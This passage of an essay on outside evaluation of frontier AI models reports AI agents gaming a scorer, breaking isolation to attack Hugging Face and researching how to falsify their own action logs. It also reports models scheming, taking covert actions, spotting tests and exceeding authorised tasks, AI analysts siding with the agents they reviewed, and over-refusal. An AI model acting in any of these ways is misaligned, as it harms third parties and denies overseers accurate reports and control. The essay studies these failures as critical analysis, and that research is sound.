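A capability test for an AI agent consists of a task, some tools, and usually a program that scores the result. Labs use the same parts to train agents through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, the program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The industry calls this package an environment. According to Epoch AI, environments can be used for reinforcement learning, benchmarking, and a simpler kind of training in which the model learns to imitate successful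 attempts.

Commercial demand is mostly for training. An employee of a start-up that makes environments told Epoch AI that requests for reinforcement learning outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. This is one person's estimate, and the products differ somewhat, since labs increasingly want training environments with many turns while most benchmarks have a single turn. Still, anyone who can build good agent tests could probably find more buyers for them as training material.

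How much a test helps a lab depends on the ability it measures. A lab has little commercial reason to make a model better at getting dangerous DNA past screening software, so it is unlikely to use SecureBio's results to train for that. It has more reason to use results from long software tasks like METR's, because customers pay for that ability. Even if METR keeps a task secret, the lab may learn what to fix from a report on how the model failed. Secrecy is also hard to guarantee when a model is tested through an API, because the task passes through the lab's servers and the evaluator has to trust the lab not to train on it.

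Defenders of evaluation answer that measuring an ability is different from improving it. If outsiders stopped, the labs would still measure their own models, and only the public would lose the information. This argument is weaker when labs lack good tests of their own, and they are starting to run short. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated because its models score too high for the tests to measure much further progress. Such a lab would find an outsider's harder tasks valuable for both measuring and training its models. The objection is therefore stronger when an evaluator's tests are better.

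Scale AI is the closest documented case of one company doing both kinds of business. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the AI industry, reports that Scale AI still produces evaluations and holds some contracts for training data. It serves the labs less than it once did because they did not want Meta to have access to the data they value most. Some of Scale AI's staff had moved to Meta, including to its safety and evaluation teams. The report does not show that Scale AI sold the same tasks for both testing and training. LMArena is also a close case, because labs use its paid evaluations to improve their models. Neither company began as a specialist in catastrophic risk, so neither is an example of the drift away from safety testing that worries Hobbhahn.

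### Would the lab have done it anyway?

These arguments are easier to settle for one piece of work than for the whole field. A simple way to test whether an evaluator substituted for the lab is to ask whether the lab would have done the work itself, done it equally well, and disclosed the results. If all three answers are yes, the evaluator duplicated work that the lab owed the public. If any answer is no, the evaluator contributed something in that respect.

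METR's capability test of GPT-5.6 Sol is not an especially strong case for outside evaluation. METR based its conclusion partly on OpenAI's own benchmark scores, so OpenAI would have done much of the work, and there is little sign that METR did it better. METR's main contribution was to publish the estimates and the warning that OpenAI left out of its summary. That is useful to readers, though a fuller system card might have given them the same information with less effort. OpenAI may also write more frankly when it knows METR will publish, but nobody outside the company can observe that.

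Outside review of a lab's risk report overlaps even more clearly with the lab's own work, because Anthropic also has its staff review its reports. Alongside *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company published both an internal review and one by METR. But internal checking missed the miscounted survey answer, which was still in the February 2026 report when METR received it.

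The August 2026 report is better evidence of whether the lab would have told anyone. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

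In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had done the analysis, perhaps well, but readers learned from METR that the public version was firmer and more reassuring than the private one supported.

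Anthropic might have corrected the impression itself. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions in the November study matched his own and that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, as ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic also discloses embarrassing things. In the August report, it revealed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter for dangerous requests. METR, for its part, could publish its conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them, so the public could only partly check them. Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

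It is also easy to deceive yourself about what would have happened otherwise. *What just happened?*, an essay on the history of AI alignment, describes how people, especially at AI companies, picked whichever alternative made their own work look good. An evaluator will tend to assume that the lab would have done nothing without it, while the lab will tend to assume that it would have done all the same work anyway. Dated drafts and internal reviews are better evidence than either side's guess, which is one reason the differences between Anthropic's public and private reports are so informative.

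Duplicated work can still be worthwhile if the second team might catch the first team's mistakes, but that requires the teams to make different ones. A researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, argues that the labs' alignment assessments are less reliable than the labs claim in system cards and risk reports. The models can probably detect when they are being tested, and might deliberately hide what they can do. The researcher notes that METR appears to broadly agree with the labs that the assessments are reliable, though with more uncertainty. If the researcher is right, METR and the labs may be making the same mistake, and METR's agreement is less reassuring than it seems.

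## Do evaluations make models look safer than the evidence shows?

Safety-washing means making a product or company look safer than the evidence warrants. A lab can do this with a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a score) if people read the score as a measure of safety when it mostly reflects the model's capability. A lab can also cite a good test by a respected evaluator as though it showed more than it did. Researchers can use statistics to check whether a benchmark score mostly reflects capability. Misleading citations are harder to catch because everything the lab says about the evaluator may be true.

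### When a safety score is mostly a capability score

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that differs most between models. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so it works decently as a single capability score.

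They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order. They counted correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average.

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 82% for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, and 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A lab could probably raise both scores by training a bigger model, without doing any safety work. However, stronger models did somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks and much worse on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They also knew more about biological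 weapons, which gave a correlation of −88% on a test where more knowledge counts as less safe.

Ren and colleagues illustrate the mix-up with calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, adds the mismatch between confidence and accuracy to a second term that nearly vanishes when the model gets almost everything right. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. For the mismatch alone, the correlation was 20.1%. A lab that presented a better Brier score as progress on honesty about uncertainty would mostly be reporting an increase in its model's knowledge.

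A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect, whatever the cause. But the lab shouldn't get credit for the improvement as safety work, because it would have come anyway as the models became more capable. The same growth in ability also made the models more knowledgeable about weapons, so a rising truthfulness score is poor evidence that the overall risk has fallen.

The models in that study are old, but newer work points broadly the same way. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on ethics and bias benchmarks often matched rankings on capability benchmarks better than they matched each other, and the results were similar for models released before and after October 2024. One bias benchmark, BBQ, tells the model that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right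 answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Rankings on BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than rankings on other bias tests. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result for a new model.

Desai and colleagues found that some safety benchmarks, those that test whether a model refuses harmful requests, measure something quite different from capability. Models that do well on them tend to do badly on tests of over-refusal, which check whether a model also turns down harmless requests. A lab that reports only the refusal score leaves out the over-refusal that tends to come with it.

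The scoring rule matters too. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and labels them safe or unsafe. Its headline metric, F1, mainly rewards catching the unsafe records. Since 52.7% are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

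They also compared 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks, which ranked the models quite differently. A small Llama model had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but the worst score for recognising safe records in R-Judge. The AgentHarm score doesn't separate refusing a task from failing at it, so a weak model may look safe partly because it can't do the task. A company that can choose its benchmarks could easily find one that makes its model look good.

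Specialist evaluators mostly avoid this problem. Results from tests like SecureBio's DNA task or METR's time horizon get more alarming as models improve, so a lab can't look safer on them by training a stronger model. A lab can still look safer if the test is too weak to bring out the model's ability, or if the lab describes the result generously.

### How much a clean result can show

A null result is a test in which the evaluator looked for a danger and did not find it. Suppose an evaluator runs n independent trials and the model behaves safely in all of them. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%. That value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

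With 100 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. If people use the model a million times in similar situations, it could fail 30,000 times. To lower that limit to one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million clean trials.

Serious failures can be too rare for a small test to catch. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the live systems of outside organisations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. At that rate, about one in 47,000, an evaluator who ran 100 trials would have a 99.8% chance of seeing no such incident. Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test environment with live internet access, so the rate is a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use.

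The 3/n rule also requires trials that are independent and represent real use, and tests of AI models rarely meet these conditions. A hundred prompts that reword the same five requests are closer to five independent trials than to a hundred. Attackers also search for a prompt that works and reuse it, rather than choosing prompts at random. According to Transformer, OpenAI said before releasing GPT-5.5 that its outside red-teamers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. That is useful to know, but a model that blocks every attack testers have found can still be vulnerable to many others.

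The tested version of a model may differ from the one people use. OpenAI did not rerun its safety evaluations on GPT-5's "pro" setting, which puts more computing power into each answer, and treated results from the ordinary setting as a good proxy. Evaluations can also make a model look safer than it is if testers fail to draw out its full abilities, graders miss bad answers, or the model recognises a test and behaves better than it otherwise would. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

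Readers often lack the figures they need to judge this. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, typically without a confidence interval, and that 81% tested only for risks their designers had specified in advance.

A test score can also exaggerate the danger. In an example from Yu and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse about 5% of hateful requests on one benchmark, but such requests made up only 0.14% of a large sample of real conversations. That implies about seven failures in every 100,000 queries. Adjusting for how rare the requests are is sensible for common, limited harms, but the result is much less reassuring for biological weapons, where one success might be enough.

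People also tend to overstate a null result as they pass it on. An evaluator writes that its team did not find an ability using certain tools and a certain amount of time. The lab presents this as agreement with its own conclusion, and a customer may then assume that independent experts found the model safe. In the summary of its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judges the model well below its human engineers at automated AI research, and adds in one sentence that METR's testing was consistent with this. Anthropic used very similar words for Claude Fable 5.1. These sentences may be accurate, but someone who reads only the summary can't tell whether METR ran a demanding test or one that almost any model would have passed.

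### Do labs explain why their results mean safety?

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, reviewed what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published about dangerous capabilities, and argued that the results mostly did not support the companies' conclusions. OpenAI, for instance, had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its model o3 did well on one of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still judged o3 to be below its high-risk threshold. Stein-Perlman found no explanation of why, or of what score would have put the model above it.

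Stein-Perlman also thought that labs often elicited their models' abilities badly. Meta had published a model's low scores on some cybersecurity tests. When other researchers repeated the tests with a better set-up, the score on one group rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman agreed with Meta that the model wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown that. He admitted cherry-picking his examples of poor elicitation, because the labs disclosed too little for a systematic study.

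A later, more systematic comparison used a reporting standard written by staff at METR, SecureBio and other organisations. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) lists 28 things a lab should report about its chemical and biological benchmarks. These include the exact model version, which safeguards were active, how testers elicited the model's abilities, how uncertain the scores are, and how human experts do on the same test. Labs should also state what results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a lab could meet every criterion with a bad test.

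Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three detailed reports from spring 2025, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. None of the three gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong.

These omissions changed how the results looked. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models, which made the scores look like ordinary progress. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. OpenAI used an easier, single-answer form of a virology test, which hid o3's improvement over its predecessor, o1. Both models scored 59% on that form, but on the harder form, which SecureBio recommended after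 OpenAI's report came out, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

System cards from 2026 are franker in places. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 falls short of helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons, but calls this judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models. It adds that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI discusses how much the model's awareness of tests limits the alignment results, and reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

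It is less clear that labs have answered Stein-Perlman's main complaint, since a lab can admit that a judgment is close without naming the result that would reverse it. Outsiders also still dispute the reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of that card on the forum LessWrong, accepts most of OpenAI's main claims but calls several others unjustified, including that the model can't do steganography (hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text).

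### What labs promise outsiders

A lab gets more credit for using outside evaluators if it has committed to letting them work properly. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, examined such commitments in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). They scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

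Scores for outside vetting were especially low. No company scored more than 25% on letting third parties vet or contribute to its evaluation methods. Anthropic scored 50% and OpenAI 25% on letting third parties repeat their evaluations, and both kept control over whether to allow it. All 12 companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators write.

Scores for external audits were higher. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored 90% because it commits to annual audits of whether it follows its framework, although SaferAI had helped write that framework. Anthropic scored 75% for roughly annual reviews of whether it followed its procedures, which don't cover whether the procedures worked.

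These scores measure written promises, and companies may do more or less than they promise. METR, for example, has published sharp criticism of Anthropic's risk reports. In February 2026, Anthropic also replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues had scored. Written promises still matter, because a company that has made none can drop an inconvenient evaluator without breaking a commitment.

Using outside evaluators can improve a lab's reputation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first on risk assessment, partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing". But the best overall grade was only a C+, for Anthropic, and the institute found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A lab can therefore improve its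 standing on testing while loosening its commitments about what it will do with the results.

### When alarming results are good publicity

Anton Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, thinks that alarming results can serve a lab's publicity just as well as reassuring ones. A finding that a model can scheme or help with hacking also suggests that the model is powerful, which suits a company that wants people to believe it is close to AGI. The media like such findings, and a model that schemed in 1% of tests makes nearly as good a headline as one that schemed in 50%. Labs can encourage this by choosing which evaluators get access and which results to feature in system cards.

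Leicht, who was writing when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, worries most that people will get used to ignoring evaluations after labs repeatedly publish worrying results and release the models anyway, with no visible disaster. Opponents of regulation could then point out that evaluators were worried about o1 as well. He argues that if evaluators' results show serious present danger, they should be demanding that the lab stop. If the results only show where the technology is heading, then the dramatic coverage is overblown and will make later, better-founded warnings easier to dismiss. He believes the second, and he wants evaluations to end in a clear recommendation, anywhere from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations".

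The dilemma leaves out the common case in which a model is dangerous without its safeguards but acceptable with them, which is more or less what Anthropic argues about Mythos 5. In that case, an alarming capability result is a good reason to build strong safeguards, and releasing the model with them doesn't mean the lab ignored the result. Leicht's prediction that the public will grow numb is plausible, but he supports it with an argument rather than measurements. His proposal would help even if he is wrong. If evaluators said whether a result concerned the present model or the general trend, it would be much easier to check later whether they had raised a false alarm.

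### The case for publishing flawed results

The best defence of the labs is that a flawed public result is better than none, because other people can correct it. Reed and colleagues could compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with human experts only because Google DeepMind had published the model's scores. Published results are also useful for purposes the lab may not have intended. According to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR used public system cards, along with private reports from companies and its own tests, to analyse incidents in which AI agents overstepped their instructions or hid what they had done.

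Criticism can also discourage openness. Reed and colleagues chose their three reports because these were among the most detailed available, while some other companies had published nothing about their flagship models. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. If companies are criticized more for detailed reports than for missing ones, cautious lawyers will advise them to publish less.

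This is a strong defence of publishing scores and methods, but a weak one of publishing bare conclusions. Outsiders who have a model's score can add a missing human baseline, but they can't do much with a statement that an evaluator's findings were consistent with the lab's. A reassuring conclusion without the evidence may even be worse than publishing nothing, because a customer or legislator who would have asked questions could assume the matter is settled.

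### Telling an informative citation from a decorative one

The most useful sign is whether the lab says, preferably before the test, which result would change its decision. Without that, "consistent with our assessment" could describe almost any outcome. It also helps if the lab says whether the evaluator ran its own tests or reviewed the lab's tests.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a group of government AI institutes, recommends that evaluators specify the configuration they tested and report uncertainty and limitations. Readers need to know the model version, whether its safeguards were on, the number of attempts, and the time and computing budget. If a lab reports no failures but leaves out the number of trials, readers can't calculate even the optimistic 3/n bound on the failure rate.

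Missing information about the evaluator is a weaker sign because it is common. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the access they had. A lab that discloses who paid for the evaluation and what the evaluator couldn't see is doing better than most.

Despite its omissions, OpenAI's paragraph about METR in the GPT-5.6 system card meets these standards fairly well, because it includes METR's doubts about its own measurement and links to the full report. The single sentences about METR in Anthropic's summaries are much less informative, however good the underlying work was. The full report is usually worth reading to see which caveats the lab dropped, whether the evaluator disagreed about anything, and what the lab changed as a result. If the evaluator has published nothing of its own, readers have only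 the lab's account of what the evaluator found.

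## What have outside evaluations found and changed?

An evaluation makes a model safer only if somebody acts on it. The lab may fix a fault, correct a public statement or decide not to release the model. Other researchers may learn something they could not have found out themselves. Outside evaluators can point to fixes, corrections and new knowledge, but it is hard to find a case where one of them stopped a release.

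It is also hard to tell whether outside evaluators caused a change, because labs usually have their own staff working on the same problem and rarely say whose work persuaded them.

### Fixes

The best-measured improvement comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025. The researchers tried to reduce covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task, for example by lying about what it has done. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against such behaviour before acting. Across 26 evaluations, covering more than 180 situations that differed from the training material, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

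Both rates of covert action fell about thirtyfold after the training. But Apollo could read the models' raw chain of thought, and it saw that the trained models reasoned more often that they were being tested. The researchers found that covert actions became rarer when a model's reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more common when it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models getting better at spotting tests, which the researchers said they could not rule out. Further testing also found some serious failures that the training had not removed.

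The training clearly caused the change within the experiment, but it is much less clear whether OpenAI's customers got a safer model. In July 2026, ten months after the study, OpenAI agents tried to disguise the records of their own actions during an attack on another company. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. The outsiders who investigated the attack did not examine how the models had been trained, so the incident does not prove that the 2025 method failed. But even a rate of 0.4% would mean 40 covert actions in every 10,000 runs, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that week.

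Most fixes are routine. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a lab decides on a release. OpenAI's work to block the jailbreaks that UK AISI found in GPT-5.6 Sol fits this description. Outside evaluators do not always get to retest. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review in July and August 2026, that OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, and that they had not verified the fixes.

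In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues examined how often labs respond to outside findings. They reviewed 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, which contained 1,120 findings. Of these, 211 concerned an identifiable model or developer and described a possible safety hazard by the standards of the labs' own frameworks, and 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and credited to the finding.

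That leaves 25 significant findings with a documented response. The labs probably did not ignore all the others. A lab counts as not having responded if it fixes a fault quietly or credits the fix to its own staff. Companies also have a decent security reason not to publicize a vulnerability they have only just fixed. The 86% is best read as the share of serious findings for which an outsider cannot check whether the lab did anything.

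Governments did not do much better. Casper and his colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, with binding action in only one case.

### Corrected public claims

An outside reviewer can also get a lab to change what it tells the public. METR first reviewed the 11 February 2026 version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, then reviewed a changed version that Anthropic sent on 3 March (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the content of the March version, and said it would publish a further review if any differences affected its opinions.

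METR similarly published two reviews of the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, the one with the miscounted survey answer. The first covered the chapter as written, and the second took account of the changes Anthropic planned to make. The order of events suggests that METR's criticism prompted at least some of those changes, though Anthropic's own reviewers may have asked for others. A planned revision is also less useful to readers than a published one.

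Less is known about what SecureBio's reviews of risk reports have achieved. Reuters reported in October 2026 that SecureBio had published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous report and was now reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio had the narrowest of Anthropic's three levels of access and needed approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access after the review. Reuters mentioned no change that Anthropic made because of the pilot.

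Anthropic itself seems to have made one important correction. After disclosing the eleven-month gap in its classifier, the company retroactively raised its rating of the risk from already known chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Someone reviewing a written argument is unlikely to find a fault like the classifier gap, because it is in the running system and the people who wrote the argument did not know about it either.

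METR's study of AI-accelerated research is the most prominent case and the hardest to judge. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 staff. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive.

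METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured improvement with an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that around 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in research, but said this figure was very uncertain.

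METR pointed out other weaknesses in the estimate. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster by comparison.

Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, saying it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People had given them quickly in informal polls, and engineers feeling 12 times as fast does not mean the company as a whole moves 12 times as fast.

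The public version of the August risk report put the speedup below a factor of two. In its review, published the same day, METR concluded that this version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It may have been correcting itself under outside pressure, but it said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Because the threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration, Anthropic could announce this without saying that its August report had been wrong.

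The timing has other possible explanations. Anthropic had been raising its public estimate of the speedup for weeks. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's study, put it at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. On the day METR's study came out, McCandlish promised an analysis of where Anthropic stood against its safety policy, according to ETV Bharat, so somebody was presumably already working on the question. A company about to sell shares to the public also has legal reasons to keep its account of its risks up to date.

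METR may well have led Anthropic to make the announcement sooner, and it made it harder for the company to leave the August account unchanged. Only people inside Anthropic could say whether it would have decided differently without METR, and they might disagree.

### Shared knowledge

Outsiders learned something from METR's study that they could not have worked out from the models on sale, even if Anthropic would have announced the same thing anyway. Mowshowitz points out that anyone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump when Claude Mythos appeared. That argument fails once the internal models are included, three of which Anthropic had finished training between July and October. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

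The study also reached people who don't read system cards. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report on Boise State Public Radio, uses the study as its main example of outside evaluators raising public awareness of AI risks, because the study prompted concern about how close the labs are to AI that builds better AI on its own.

Outsiders can also compare companies that would not show each other their internal data. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a single pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the danger from AI agents working inside the labs. No single lab could have produced it. Its usefulness did not depend on any of the four changing its plans, so the number of faults fixed is a poor measure of this sort of work.

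The most detailed outside work so far is the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate the agents' behavior. Two were from METR, and the third was Greenblatt, working under contract to METR. They were supposed to have two days at OpenAI's offices and ended up with six, over three visits. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

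According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking benchmark in which many tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions because they believed the scorer would read them. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully much earlier and with far less effort.

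This information is valuable to anyone who runs large numbers of agents, including OpenAI's competitors. The investigators also got better evidence by being open about what they lacked. For their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After their draft report described the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. To check how complete these were, the investigators tried to trace each of 100 randomly sampled messages to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

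The investigation still had serious limits. It covered seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, the broader pattern of similar incidents, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the investigators could not question that model because OpenAI had shut it down.

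The investigators also could not read all the evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents missed a large amount of data when making an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They often took the side of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, the agent in the transcript had submitted malicious code under an innocent description, and the AI analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive.

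GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did the analysis. METR says it found no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed. Mother Jones concluded that this was "not exactly a complete study", and quoted Greenblatt as saying that the AI agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

That criticism is fair, but applies much more to some findings than to others. The investigators could check the number of agents and messages against the data by several methods. Their findings about what the agents were trying to do, and how skilfully they worked together, depend more on excerpts that an unreliable model selected and explained. METR makes much the same distinction, and says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. Without AI help, the investigators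 could not have completed a similar investigation in six days.

It is hard to credit the investigation with any particular fix. OpenAI drew on it for its own report, which METR did not see before publication and did not check. Earlier outside tests did not prevent the incident either. METR had already drawn attention to cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, which was the right kind of behaviour to warn about, but that model supplied only about 5% of the attackers. Charnock and colleagues use the incident to argue that testing a model before release misses much of the danger inside the labs, and the other 95% of the attackers are good evidence for their point.

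### Has an outside test ever stopped a release?

A ControlAI adviser, writing in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked or delayed. The closest thing to a counterexample is from May 2025, when Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research had advised against deploying an early version, even inside the company, because its tests had found so much scheming and deception. Anthropic said it had since fixed a fault in that version, and it released a later one.

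Anthropic did not release the version Apollo objected to, but that is weak evidence that Apollo stopped a release. Labs routinely replace early versions before a launch, and the system card does not describe any delay because of Apollo's advice. The advice may have made Anthropic work harder on the problem.

Labs sometimes stop a release themselves. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. Reuters described the tests as internal, and there is no public sign that an outside evaluator took part in the decision. Apollo and OpenAI had worked together on tests for this sort of deception,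 so outside evaluators may have had some indirect influence, but that is a guess.

The Astra decision counts against the view that a lab will always release a finished model whatever the tests find, but it doesn't show that outsiders can make a lab stop. The adviser is right that the public record contains no clear case of an outside evaluator blocking or delaying a model that a lab was ready to release. That record is thin, though. A lab that delayed a launch by a week to deal with an evaluator's findings would not have to tell anyone, and the evaluator might not be allowed to.

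The claim is also less damning than it sounds, because evaluators have rarely asked a lab to hold back a model. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, and it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models in the August report was low. Neither conclusion gave a lab a reason to delay a release. In the best-known case of an evaluator advising against deployment, Apollo told Anthropic not to deploy a version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic did not deploy that version. The adviser's argument would be much stronger if evaluators had objected to many launches and the labs had gone ahead with all of them. The adviser could reply that evaluators might object more often if they did not need the labs' permission to test the next model.

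## How does being chosen by the client affect what an evaluator reports?

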